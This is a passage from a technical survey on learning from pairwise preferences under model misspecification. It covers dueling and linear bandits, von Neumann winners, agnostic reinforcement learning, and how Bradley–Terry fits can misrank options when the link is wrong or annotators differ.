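We adapted the construction to comparisons by assuming that the Bradley–Terry model holds for the true rewards. Any two ordinary arms are then evenly matched. With ε = 0.05, a* has a reward of 0.15 and wins 53.8% of its duels. The linear model predicts every win probability to within 2.5 percentage points, the same accuracy as in the MinMaxDB example.

Each duel can test two new arms, so the search can go twice as fast, but the learner still loses at least 2.2ε per round over the first 250,000 rounds. This calculation assumes that the learner recognises a* the first time it plays it. In practice the loss would last much longer, because distinguishing 53.8% from 50% takes hundreds of duels.

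The upper bound also seems to carry over. The learner can compare each well-chosen arm with one fixed arm many times, convert the win rates into reward differences by inverting the link function, and fit θ to those differences. The modelling error in each difference is at most 2ε, so with enough comparisons, the arm it selects is within 4ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best. This is only a sketch, and it assumes the link function is correct. If the win probabilities are slightly off, inverting the link can magnify the error, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues calculate that the multiplier exceeds 22,000 when rewards range from −5 to 5.

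### A learner that trusts its model too much

LinUCB, a standard algorithm, can do worse than a bound of order ε√d·T. It fits θ by least squares and plays the arm with the highest plausible reward, where "plausible" allows for noise but not for modelling error. Lattimore and colleagues give an example in which the available arms change over time and LinUCB's loss per round does not shrink as ε shrinks.

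The true weights are (½, −½). In the first half of the rounds, the learner must alternate between the arms (ε, 0) and (0, ε). Their linear rewards are ε/2 and −ε/2, and modelling errors of −ε and +ε swap the two. The fit therefore approaches (−½, ½), with both signs wrong. In the second half, the learner chooses between (2, 1), whose true reward is ½, and (0, 0), whose reward is 0. It predicts −½ for the better arm, so it picks the other one and loses ½ in every remaining round. A smaller ε only increases the number of rounds the learner needs to become this confident.

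If the learner knows ε, it can add an allowance for modelling error to each arm's plausible reward, which brings the regret back to about d√T + ε√d·T. Lattimore and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could do this without knowing ε, but the master algorithm of Foster, Gentile and colleagues later did so for rewards. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli, 2026) extends the same rate to available arms that follow a random process whose dependence on its past fades quickly enough.

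### When the linear loss disappears

An algorithm can test the features before relying on them. In *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) propose one that samples d + 1 arms repeatedly, uses the first d to predict the reward of the last, and compares this prediction with the observed rewards. If the two agree to within the noise, the algorithm uses a linear method from then on. Otherwise it ignores the features, and its regret is of order √(KT).

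The test works only when the linear prediction misses by at least some fixed amount for nearly every choice of d + 1 arms. If it doesn't miss by that much for a fraction β of the choices, the regret bound includes a term of order βT, so the bound grows linearly in T unless β is negligible. Ghosh and colleagues tried the algorithm on Yahoo search-ranking data, grouped into 500 arms with 50 features, where a linear fit was off by 0.15 on average and the mean reward was 1.13. With 70 samples per arm, the algorithm detected the misfit and dropped the features. With 10 samples per arm, it failed to detect the misfit and had the high regret of the linear method.

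The test is likely to miss a single good arm. In the million-arm example, a random sample of 1,002 arms includes a* only about 0.1% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues also prove a more general limit, that any algorithm whose regret is of order d√T on every linear problem must have regret proportional to T on some problem where just one arm departs from the linear model. Their proof uses about √T arms. An algorithm with such low regret on linear problems plays some arm only a constant number of times, so it might well not notice if that arm were the best. Ignoring the features would give a regret of about T^(3/4) on the same problem, so the regret proportional to T here results from requiring the algorithm to learn quickly when the model is right.

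The loss can also disappear if the model's errors are small for arms that are close to the best. In *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, Liu, Yin and Wang (2023) call a model *gap-adjusted* if, for some ρ below 1, its error at each arm is at most ρ times the arm's gap, which is how far its reward falls short of the best arm's. The model must be exactly right about the best arm but can be far off about bad ones. With ρ = 0.7, it can be off by 1.4 for an arm that is 2 worse than the best. A weaker version of the condition also allows the model to be off by the same constant on every arm, which suits preference learning because the constant cancels when two rewards are compared. The length-only class from the kettle example fails both versions because no model in it ranks Medium strictly first.

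The proof bounds the regret by itself. When the learner plays an arm,

true gap ≤ gap according to the model + ρ · true gap

so the true gap is at most the model's gap divided by 1 − ρ. The usual analysis of LinUCB then takes care of the model's gap. As the learner improves, it plays arms with smaller gaps, and the modelling errors in its data shrink too. Liu and colleagues get a regret of order d√T/(1−ρ) from essentially unmodified LinUCB, with no term proportional to T. The same idea should help in duels, where the error in a reward difference is at most 2ρ times that round's regret, though a proof would have to redo the analysis for a logistic fit.

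The theorem requires ρ to be below about 1/(8d√(log T)). With 10 features, a million rounds and the other constants set to 1, the error can be at most 0.4% of the gap. Liu and colleagues suggest that LinUCB tolerates a ρ of about 0.19 even over a trillion rounds, but that figure leaves out the factor 8d. They conjecture that some other algorithm can achieve regret of order √T/(1−ρ) for every ρ below 1.

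The million-arm example limits this conjecture. Its linear model is exact at a* and off by at most a third of the gap at every other arm, so it is gap-adjusted with ρ = 0.33. Yet every learner's loss grows in proportion to T until it has tried a good share of the arms. For a fixed ρ, the number of arms in such an example can grow exponentially with d. A bound of order √T can therefore hold for every ρ below 1 only if the bound also grows exponentially with d.

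### Several imperfect sources

So far the reward class has been wrong, but the labels have matched the reward the designer has in mind. The reward class can also be right while annotators, experts or automated judges give labels that don't match that reward. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) study a learner that gets labels from M such sources.

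In each of T episodes, the learner runs a policy and records the resulting sequence of states and actions. It also runs a fixed reference policy, and each source then picks the better of the two sequences. An ideal judge would prefer the learner's sequence with probability p*ₜ, which depends on the true reward difference through a known link function. Source m prefers it with probability pₜᵐ. The *deviation budget* ω limits the total difference:

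Σₜ |pₜᵐ − p*ₜ| ≤ ω for every source m

This must hold no matter which policies the learner runs. Regret is the total shortfall in the probability that the ideal judge prefers the learner's sequence to the reference.

If the reward is linear in d features and the learner knows how its actions change the state, the regret of Shi and colleagues' algorithm is at most of order d√(T/M) + dω, up to logarithms. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee less than the order of the larger of √(T/M) and ω. So the bounds match except for the dependence on d. The table shows √(T/M) + ω for a million episodes, leaving out d and the logarithms:

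| Budget ω | Average deviation, in percentage points | 1 source | 25 sources | 400 sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.002 | 1,020 | 220 | 70 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 1,200 | 400 | 250 |
| 25,000 | 2.5 | 26,000 | 25,200 | 25,050 |

Extra sources help when ω is well below √(T/M), because averaging their labels reduces the noise, but they hardly help when ω is well above it. The paper's main result is that the same algorithm covers both regimes.

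The algorithm gives less weight to uncertain comparisons, as Di and colleagues' method does, so the deviations add only a multiple of ω to the regret. Pooling all the labels and allowing only for noise can give regret of order ω√T, which for ω = 200 means 200,000 instead of 200. Shi and colleagues base this comparison on earlier results about corrupted linear bandits.

Extra sources help less if the learner must also learn how its actions change the state. The regret bound gains a term of order √T that does not depend on M, because all the sources compare the same two sequences and adding more of them gives no new information about the environment.

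The user has to choose ω, as with Di and colleagues' tolerance, and the guarantee fails if the true budget is larger. Shi and colleagues suggest √(T/M), which keeps the fast rate. With a million episodes, this value allows a total deviation of 1,000 from a single source but only 200 from each of 25 sources.

### Errors that fade and errors that stay

A deviation budget suits temporary errors. For example, new annotators may misread the guidelines for a week, or a faulty interface may swap some labels until someone fixes it. Once the errors stop, the total deviation stops growing, and the average loss per episode goes to zero as the learner continues.

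With a constant bias, however, the guarantee becomes a constant loss per episode. Suppose every source always prefers longer answers slightly more than the ideal judge does. The budget ω has to hold for every sequence of policies, including one that keeps producing the comparison with the largest bias, so ω must be at least that bias times T. For a fixed bias, the budget is therefore equivalent to a uniform error.

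Shi and colleagues' lower bound uses a bias of this kind. The ideal judge prefers one of two actions to the reference with probability ½ + ω/T and is indifferent between the other and the reference, while every source flips a fair coin in every episode. However many sources there are, the labels contain no information about which action is better, so on average the learner picks the wrong one half the time and loses ω/2 in total.

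Biases that differ between sources can be less harmful than the budget suggests. If one source scores long answers 2.5 points too high and another scores them 2.5 points too low, their average label is exactly right. The bound still adds 25,000 over a million episodes, because it limits each source's error separately and doesn't account for errors that cancel.

The analysis also still assumes that the true reward is in the learner's class. As with flipped labels, one could try to drop this assumption by counting the distance to the nearest reward in the class as deviation, but this weakens the guarantee. In the rates that Buyukkalayci and colleagues list for ordinary linear bandits with changing arms, a fixed error of up to ε adds about ε√d·T to the regret, while a total corruption of C adds about d^(3/2)·C. Treating the fixed error as corruption, with C = εT, therefore makes the added regret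 about d times larger. More sources wouldn't reduce it, since even sources that followed the true reward exactly would all deviate from the nearest reward in the same way.

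## Competing with a set of policies instead of assuming a reward function

The guarantees so far all contain a term for how far the model is from the truth. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) avoids this term by not modelling preferences. It fixes a set of policies before learning starts, such as all decision trees of a certain size, and requires the learner to do as well as the best of them. People's preferences can then take any form, including cycles. But comparisons don't give policies a score, so it isn't obvious what "best" means.

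### The best choice may have to be random

Two policies can duel just as two options can. A context is drawn at random, each policy picks an option, and a person compares the two options. The average margins form a preference matrix M whose rows and columns are policies.

A *Condorcet winner* is a policy that beats every other policy, and most earlier work on dueling bandits assumed that one exists. Dudík and colleagues tested this assumption with simulated users on 136 ranking functions from a web-search dataset. As they sampled larger groups of these functions, the share of groups containing a Condorcet winner fell rapidly.

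Rock-paper-scissors has no Condorcet winner:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A learner that always plays the same option loses every duel against one of the others. Playing two different options doesn't solve the problem because, as Saha and Krishnamurthy point out, an opponent who knows both picks can always beat them by an average margin of at least ½. But a learner that picks each option with probability ⅓ ties with every opponent.

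Policies can form a cycle even when each user's preferences are consistent. Suppose three types of user are equally common. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. If the set contains only the policies "always A", "always B" and "always C", then "always A" beats "always B", "always B" beats "always C", and "always C" beats "always A", each with the support of two of the three types.

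A *von Neumann winner* is a set of probabilities W over the policies such that, for every policy ρ in the set,

Σ W(π) M(π, ρ) ≥ 0

where the sum runs over all policies π. A policy drawn from W therefore wins at least half its duels against any single policy. Such a W always exists, by the same minimax argument that guarantees MinMaxDB a solution in each round. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only von Neumann winner.

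In practice the mixture is usually small. In over a million preference matrices sampled from the search data, no von Neumann winner used more than five rankers, and the vast majority used one or three.

Duplicates don't affect the von Neumann winner, which matters because many policies in a large set may behave identically. They can change which option has the highest *Borda count*, its average probability of beating the others. Suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. B has a higher Borda count than A, 65% against 60%. If we add two copies of B, its count falls to 57.5% and A comes first. The von Neumann winner is A in both cases.

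Some methods for training language models now have the same goal. *Nash learning from human feedback*, the subject of *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), looks for a regularised von Neumann winner among all possible policies.

### Sparring

Dudík and colleagues' simplest learner runs two copies of Exp4.P, an algorithm for ordinary contextual bandits. Exp4.P keeps a weight for every policy, picks options according to the weighted votes, and raises the weights of policies that would have chosen well. In each round, one copy picks option a, the other picks option b, and the two options duel. If the outcome is r, the first copy receives r as its reward and the second receives −r.

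The rewards depend on what the other copy does, and the other copy is learning too. Exp4.P can handle this because its guarantee allows an adversary to set the rewards. With high probability, each copy does nearly as well as any fixed policy π would have done in its place. Let P be the preference matrix in a given round, and let B be the maximum shortfall, which is of order √(KT ln|Π|) for K options, T rounds and |Π| policies. Then

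Σ P(π(x), b) − Σ r ≤ B

Σ P(π(x), a) + Σ r ≤ B

where the sums run over rounds. Adding the two inequalities cancels r, and halving the result gives

½ Σ [ P(π(x), a) + P(π(x), b) ] ≤ B

The left side sums, over all rounds, the average margin by which π would have beaten the learner's two picks. Its maximum over the set is the learner's *policy regret*. The bound contains no ε, and it holds even if an adversary chooses the contexts and preference matrices.

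Sparring also solves the earlier example in which MinMaxDB's class contained only ties. If the set contains one policy for each of the two options, sparring soon favours the winner, because it learns directly from wins and losses rather than through a model that can't represent them. However, its regret bound still grows with the number of options, K. With a million options, a million rounds and ln|Π| = 10, the bound is larger than the number of rounds, T, even without its constants.

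The √T rate is the best possible, but the algorithm has to store and update a weight for every policy. That is feasible for 22,000 policies but not for all decision trees of a useful size.

### Exploring first and solving the game afterwards

A classification oracle can search a large set of policies without listing them. Dudík and colleagues use one in a two-stage method. For the first m rounds, the learner compares pairs of options chosen uniformly at random. It then uses these data to compute an approximate von Neumann winner and draws both options from it in every remaining round.

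The random comparisons are enough to estimate the margin between any two policies π and ρ. In a given round, the learner happens to compare π's option with ρ's option, in that order, with probability 1/K². If it multiplies the outcome by K² when this happens and records 0 otherwise, the average is correct. The price is a variance of up to K², so the standard error after m rounds is about K/√m. Making the estimates accurate to within ε for all pairs of policies at once takes about

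m = (K²/ε²) · ln(|Π|/δ)

rounds, up to a constant, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With 10 options, ε = 0.05 and a logarithm of 10, that is 400,000 rounds.

The learner must now choose how long to explore. Write L for the logarithm. Exploration can cost up to 1 per round, and afterwards the loss per round is at most about K√(L/m), so the total is at most about

m + KT√(L/m)

This bound is smallest when m = (KT√L/2)^(2/3), which makes the second term twice the first. The regret is therefore of order K^(2/3) T^(2/3) L^(1/3). For a million rounds, with the constants set to 1, the learner explores for 63,000 rounds and the bound is 189,000, compared with 10,000 for sparring.

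The rate is slower because the algorithm explores terrible options as often as promising ones. Dudík and colleagues defend this approach on the grounds that large companies' systems often can't update an exploration strategy while it runs.

It remains to solve the game. The matrix of policies is enormous, but only the options that each policy picks in the m recorded contexts matter, so the learner can work with these instead. Dudík and colleagues give two ways to do this:

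- *SparringFPL* again plays two copies of an algorithm against each other, this time on the recorded data. At each step, each copy adds random noise to the record so far and asks the oracle for the policy that would have done best against the other copy's past choices. The result is an equal mixture of all the policies that one copy chose.
- *ProjectedGD* keeps a single mixture. It asks the oracle for the policy that beats this mixture by most, adjusts the mixture slightly to counter it, and uses further oracle calls to make sure that the result is still a mixture of policies in the set.

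SparringFPL and ProjectedGD both run in polynomial time, but the polynomials are large. In the running example, with 22,000 policies, their bounds allow about 10¹¹ and 10¹² oracle calls respectively, ignoring constants. Sparring with Exp4.P needs about 4 × 10¹⁰ weight updates, so it is faster as well as more accurate. The oracle helps only when the set of policies is too large to list.

### A barrier to combining speed and accuracy

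MinMaxDB achieves √T regret but assumes realizability. For ordinary contextual bandits, algorithms using an oracle have achieved √T regret without realizability since 2011, and in 2014 Agarwal and colleagues published one that needs far fewer calls to a classification oracle. Saha and Krishnamurthy show why the 2014 proof doesn't carry over to duels.

The proof relies on estimates of every policy's regret. In every round t, and for every policy,

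true regret ≤ 2 × estimate + c/√t

estimate ≤ 2 × true regret + c/√t

where c depends at most logarithmically on t. In duels, the regret of a policy is the margin by which its strongest opponent in the set would beat it. Consider three options without context, with one policy for each:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b | −1 | 0 | ε |
| c | 0 | −ε | 0 |

Here ε is a small margin, not a modelling error. Option a is the best choice because nothing beats it. Option b is terrible because a always beats it. Option c is nearly optimal because it ties with a and loses to b by only ε, so its regret is ε.

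The only way to estimate ε is to compare b with c. But a would beat b by 1 and tie with c, so each of these comparisons adds ½ to the regret. In duels, the regret of a good option can depend on how it does against a terrible one, whereas in an ordinary bandit the learner can estimate the regret of a good policy by playing good policies, which adds little regret.

With a million rounds and the constant c set to 1, the two conditions require the final estimate for option c to be at most 0.003 if ε is 0.001, and at least 0.0035 if ε is 0.008. The learner must therefore tell these two cases apart. Since each outcome is +1 or −1, doing so correctly even 84% of the time takes about 82,000 comparisons of b with c. These add 41,000 to the regret, or 0.04 per round. With 100 times as many rounds, the values of ε to distinguish are ten times smaller, so the learner needs 100 times as many comparisons.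 The regret per round therefore doesn't fall as T grows, and total regret grows in proportion to T.

This rules out every algorithm that maintains such estimates for all policies, including all the oracle-efficient agnostic algorithms for ordinary bandits that Saha and Krishnamurthy knew of. Other algorithms may still work, because a learner can do well without knowing ε. Playing a in every round incurs no regret, and even playing c in every round incurs regret of only 8,000, or 8√T, when ε is 0.008. Sparring with Exp4.P achieves √T regret on this problem without estimating ε accurately, and Saha and Krishnamurthy leave open whether an oracle-efficient algorithm can too.

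No published algorithm seems to settle this question for duels. *Taming the Monster Every Context* mentions an efficient 2025 algorithm by Saha and Schapire for linear problems only. The most relevant progress is for ordinary bandits. *Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (Banihashem and Hajiaghayi, 2026) gives the first oracle-efficient algorithm whose regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, when an adversary chooses the losses. The best earlier rate was T^(2/3). Sparring needs a learner of this kind, so the obvious idea is to run two copies of the new algorithm against each other.

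The theorem doesn't cover this case directly, because it assumes that the adversary fixes all the losses before play begins, whereas a sparring partner reacts to earlier rounds. But the main inequality in the proof concerns a single round and holds for any loss function in that round, whatever happened before. Applying it round by round should give each copy an expected regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, against any policy chosen in advance. This is only a sketch, and the result would be weaker than Dudík and colleagues' guarantee, which holds with high probability against whichever policy turns out to be best. The learner would also need extra context samples, as in the original theorem.

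Even if the sketch is right, the result would be mainly theoretical. In the running example, the logarithmic factor is about 17 and raises the bound to roughly 174,000, which is hardly better than the bound for exploring first. The running time is polynomial, but with the settings used in the proof, the algorithm would take more than 10¹⁰⁰ gradient steps in every round.

### The best policy in the set may be poor

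An agnostic guarantee has no term for modelling error because it compares the learner only with policies in the set. If all of those policies perform poorly, the learner can have zero regret and still perform poorly.

In the example with three types of user, an equal mixture of always A, always B and always C is a von Neumann winner, so a learner that plays it has no regret on average. A policy that gives each type its favourite would win 83% of its duels against this mixture. The learner's regret doesn't show this, because no policy in the set looks at the user's type. Detecting it would require duels against a policy from outside the set.

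The remedy is a larger set, which requires relatively little extra data. There are 27 ways to assign one of three options to each of three types. Including them all triples ln|Π| but raises the √T bound by a factor of only 1.7. The von Neumann winner then gives every type its favourite. With 10 options and 1,000 distinct contexts, the set of all policies has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ members, but the bound for a million rounds is only about 152,000, ignoring constants. The obstacle is computation, since sparring with Exp4.P would need 10¹⁰⁰⁰ weights.

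### When choices have consequences

When each choice affects what the learner faces next, as in a conversation or a game, a larger set of policies can also require much more data. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies problems with H steps, A actions at each step and S possible states. The learner sees rewards rather than comparisons, and must find a policy within ε of the best one in its set without assuming anything about the environment.

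In the worst case, this takes an amount of data of order

min( A^H, |Π|, S·A ) / ε²

Each term corresponds to a simple strategy: acting at random and reweighting the results, trying every policy in turn, or learning what to do in every state. With two actions and 20 steps, the first term is about a million. In the one-step problems above, the data requirement grew only with the logarithm of |Π|.

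Many sets of policies are easier than this. Jia and colleagues measure the difficulty by a set's *spanning capacity*, which is the largest number of different state–action pairs that the policies in the set can reach between them at any single step of any environment without randomness.

For example, suppose each policy takes action 1 in one particular state and action 0 everywhere else. There are as many such policies as states, but in a 20-step episode their spanning capacity is only 21, because there are only 20 points at which a policy can leave the path of all zeros. If the set instead contains every policy and there are enough states, two actions and 20 steps give a spanning capacity of about a million.

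A large spanning capacity makes learning slow because the only reward in an environment may be at one of these state–action pairs. The learner has to try them one by one, as with the one good arm among a million, and comparing episodes in pairs at best halves the number of rounds.

If the learner has a simulator it can restart from any state, spanning capacity almost completely determines how much data it needs. Jia and colleagues prove that the amount needed is between order C/ε² and order H·C·ln|Π|/ε², where C is the spanning capacity and the dependence on the confidence level is left out. In a one-step problem, C is at most the number of options, so the number of options plays the same role there.

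Without a simulator, a small spanning capacity does not guarantee that learning is feasible. Jia and colleagues build environments from a huge number of combination locks, each of which opens only after a long sequence of correct actions. Every episode starts at a random lock, and the learner practically never sees the same one twice, so it can't work out a sequence by trial and error. For some sets of policies, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with H even though the spanning capacity grows much more slowly. Learning becomes feasible if the set also has the *sunflower property*, meaning that every policy behaves like some member of a small core group unless the episode passes through one of a few states specific to that policy.

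Being agnostic also prevents the learner from exploiting an easy environment. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, constructs problems in which one fixed data distribution would adequately cover everything that any policy in the set might visit. Known methods that assume a correct class of value functions can exploit this coverage, but an agnostic learner, even with a simulator, needs an amount of data that grows with the spanning capacity, which is exponential in H in this construction.

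An expert can help, but only under the realizability assumption that the expert's policy is in the learner's set. In Li's setting, the learner can ask how much reward the expert would go on to collect after taking a given action in a given state. Under this assumption, an existing algorithm, AggreVaTe, needs only about H²·ln|Π|/ε² episodes, and A times as many questions, whatever the spanning capacity. Li shows that this advantage can disappear if the expert's policy is outside the set, and that in the worst case the learner needs a number of simulator runs or questions proportional to the spanning capacity.

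In Li's example, the learner makes a series of two-way choices. One particular sequence earns a reward of 1. Nearly all the others lead to a random final question, one of about 2^H, with a reward of 1 for the right answer. The policies in the learner's set all give the same final answer to every question, which is right only about half the time, so the learner needs to find the one good sequence. The best policy in the set follows that sequence and does exactly as well as the expert. But the learner can infer almost nothing from the expert's feedback about which choices to make, because the feedback describes what happens if the expert takes over. Unlike these policies, the expert knows every answer and can expect a reward of 1 after almost any early choice.

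## Fitting Bradley–Terry to comparisons it did not generate

Competing with a fixed set of policies avoids modelling people's preferences, but developers of language models usually fit Bradley–Terry rewards by maximum likelihood and then look for responses with a high reward. To isolate the error that the Bradley–Terry assumption introduces, suppose that every option has its own free reward parameter and that data are unlimited. The reward class then can't be too small, so only the preference model can be wrong.

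### Equal comparisons rank options by Borda count

As derived earlier, the fit matches each option's expected number of wins. If all pairs of K options are equally common in the data, this means that

Σⱼ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ for every option i

where the sums run over the other options. The right side is K − 1 times option i's Borda count. Now add ½ to both sides, which is the value of σ when option i meets itself. The left side becomes S(rᵢ), where

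S(t) = σ(t − r₁) + σ(t − r₂) + … + σ(t − r_K)

S is the same increasing function of t for every option, so one option has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for reward learning. It adds a small penalty on large rewards, without which the reward of an option that never loses would grow without limit. The penalty doesn't affect the result. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying identity back to Zermelo and shows that the result holds whenever the two options in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, even if some pairs are more common than others. Each opponent then counts in proportion to how often it appears.

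The ranking from a Bradley–Terry fit can contradict the majority. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), five people compare three colours. Two prefer red to green and green to blue, while three prefer blue to red and red to green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But red wins 7 of its 10 votes and blue only 6, so the fit ranks red first. By our calculation, the fit predicts that red beats blue 58% of the time, although only 40% of the people prefer red to blue.

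Many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority verdict before fitting. Halpern and colleagues point out that the fit then ranks options by how many majority contests they win, which is the *Copeland rule*. In the colour example, this puts blue first.

If only the link is wrong, the Borda result implies that the fit still ranks all the options correctly, even though its rewards and predicted probabilities are wrong. Suppose everyone shares the same true rewards, or *utilities*, and an option's chance of winning is some increasing function of the difference in utility, but not the logistic one. An option with a higher utility then does better against every common opponent and wins the direct match-up more than half the time, so it has a higher Borda count and the fit ranks it higher.

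### A wrong link can reverse the order

This no longer holds when the comparisons are unbalanced. In a small example of ours, the utilities are 0.1 for option i, 0 for k, −0.9 for a and −1.9 for b. The true link is the normal distribution function, so i beats k 54% of the time. But the data contain only three of the six pairs:

| Comparison | Difference in utility | True win rate | Fitted difference in reward |
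|---|---|---|---|
| i over a | 1.0 | 84.1% | 1.67 |
| a over b | 1.0 | 84.1% | 1.67 |
| k over b | 1.9 | 97.1% | 3.52 |

These pairs form a chain, so the fit can match all three win rates exactly. It places i above b by 1.67 + 1.67 = 3.34, and k above b by 3.52. This puts k above i by 0.18, so the model predicts that i beats k only 45% of the time. More data on the same pairs will not change this.

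The reversal happens because the logistic function approaches 1 more slowly than the normal distribution function does, so Bradley–Terry can reproduce a very high win rate only with a disproportionately large difference in reward. A utility gap of 1 becomes a reward gap of 1.67, but a utility gap of 1.9 becomes a reward gap of 3.52. One gap of 1.9 therefore counts for more than two gaps of 1, which add up to a larger difference in utility but a reward difference of only 3.34.

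Nothing in the data would reveal the problem, because the model fits every observed pair perfectly. Reweighting the pairs and refitting, which can sometimes expose a wrong model, would leave the rewards unchanged. Comparing i with k directly helps. If the other three pairs stay equally common, the fit ranks i first once i–k makes up a little over 3% of the data.

Learners that choose their own pairs rarely produce balanced data. MinMaxDB satisfies the independence condition within a round because it draws both options from one mixture. But the mixture changes as the algorithm learns, and data pooled from several mixtures usually don't look like independent draws from any single one. Public leaderboards have a similar problem. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting Bradley–Terry to users' votes, and it deliberately collects more comparisons of new and highly ranked models (Gölz, Haghtalab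 and Yang, 2025, *Distortion of AI Alignment*).

### Learning without a known link

One response is to estimate the link along with the rewards. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) does this with isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing curve that fits best. But no method of this kind can determine whether i ranks above k in the four-option example, because a normal link with i above k fits the three win rates exactly, and so does a logistic link with k above i.

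*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) gives a condition under which the data are rich enough to determine the shape of the link up to scale. Roughly, people must compare all three pairs in many triples of responses, with a wide range of reward differences. The condition works because the reward difference between the first and third responses in a triple must equal the sum of the differences between the first and second and between the second and third. The chain in the example contains no such triple.

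Kallus's learners look for the policy with the highest reward among those within a set distance of a reference policy. One of them fits a non-decreasing link function to the comparisons for each candidate policy, then selects the policy with the best fit. Under suitable conditions, it converges to the optimal policy as the data grow. The scale of the rewards need not be known, because the user sets the maximum distance from the reference policy. The convergence theorem still assumes realizability, but for the policy class, which must contain the optimal policy.

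Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, avoid the link by never adding up differences along a chain. Their algorithm compares the current policy directly with a slightly changed version and uses only the winner. They designed it for tasks where each run of a policy earns a total return. In each round, the algorithm:

1. adds a small random vector v to the policy's d parameters
2. runs both policies to collect N pairs of batches, with D runs in each batch
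3. asks a judge which batch in each pair has the higher average return
4. moves the parameters along v if the changed policy wins most of these comparisons, and in the opposite direction if it loses most of them

If the link is increasing and symmetric, the batch with the higher average wins more than half the time, so the majority is usually right when N is large. On average, a step in the winning direction then points partly along the gradient, and the policy improves.

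What this guarantees is weaker than optimality. Zhang and Ying assume that the link is smooth, with a positive slope g′(0) at zero, and that average return changes smoothly with the parameters. After T rounds of a task with H steps, a policy picked at random from those visited has an expected gradient of order at most

√d · ( √(H/T) + 1/(√g′(0) · N^(1/4)) + √ε_D )

up to logarithmic factors. Here ε_D is the smallest difference in average return that batches of D runs reliably reveal, which is itself at most of order H/√D. A small gradient means that no slight change to the policy would help much. The policy may still be far worse than the best one. The bound also falls slowly, since halving the last two terms takes 16 times as many pairs and 16 times as many runs in each batch.

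The batches are necessary because, even with an increasing link, the policy that wins most single comparisons may not have the higher average reward. Suppose one policy always earns 1, and another earns 10 in 30% of runs and nothing in the rest. The second policy earns 3 on average, but a nearly noiseless judge who compares single runs prefers it only 30% of the time. A judge who compares averages of ten runs prefers it 91% of the time, counting ties as half. Zhang and Ying concede that people may be poor at judging the average of a large batch. Their experiments used simulated judges, and the published version of *Sign-SZPO* presents the experiments as a proof of concept.

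These methods also assume that the same link function applies to every pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers the case where people look more closely at some pairs than at others, so that the same difference in utility produces clear preferences on one pair and near-random choices on another. In its first example, attention is ten times higher for B against C than for A against C.

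In a version with our own numbers, the utilities are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. A beats each of the others 52.5% of the time, and B beats C 62.2% of the time. A wins both its match-ups, but B has the higher Borda count, 54.9% against 52.5%. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore ranks B first, even if all pairs are equally common. According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, a richer model class, a prior or more data would not fix this kind of failure.

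### Annotators who want different things

So far, all annotators have had the same utilities. Suppose instead that 60% of annotators assign a utility of 1 to A and 0.9 to B, while the other 40% assign 0 to A and 1 to B. The mean utility is 0.60 for A and 0.94 for B. Each annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities and picks B with probability σ(β(u(B) − u(A))), where a large β means that choices contain little noise.

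| β | How often B beats A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 3 | 64% |
| 10 | 56% |
| 16 | 50% |
| 100 | 40% |

When annotators are nearly noiseless, the comparisons reflect only how many people prefer each option, so A wins with 60%. With more noise, the 60% who slightly prefer A often pick B, while the 40% who strongly prefer B still nearly always pick it. The comparisons then also reflect how strongly people feel, and the fit ranks B first whenever β is below about 16.

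Siththaranjan and colleagues use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as an annotator's identity. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, although the few students who need them lose far more than the others gain.

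They also prove that the fit ranks options by mean utility if people's deviations from the mean are independent and identically distributed across options, apart from some unusual distributions. This condition allows a lot of disagreement, but it fails when some options divide people more than others, as in the example above, where opinions differ by 1 about A and by only 0.1 about B.

Unlimited data don't solve the problem in general. Gölz and colleagues give a construction that works for any β. With β = 10, for example, about 4.8% of annotators have a utility of 1 for a special option and 0 for the rest. Everyone else has a utility of 0 for the special option and 0.01 for each of the others. The shares are chosen so that every option beats every other exactly 50% of the time, yet the special option has a mean utility of 0.048, five times that of any other. The data would look the same whichever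 option was special, so a learner can only guess which one it is.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a similar example, in which pooled comparisons look like indifference even though one response has the highest mean reward. This happens because the link function is nonlinear. If win probabilities were linear in utility differences, averaging them over annotators would also average the utilities, and the Borda count would rank options by mean utility.

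The impossibility also depends on asking each annotator for only one comparison. With several comparisons per person, a learner could detect that people who choose the special option over one alternative tend to choose it over the others. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repetitions per person are needed to recover the ranking by average utility. Most preference datasets for language models pool annotators anonymously, which discards the record of which comparisons came from the same person.

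### How much utility the fit can lose

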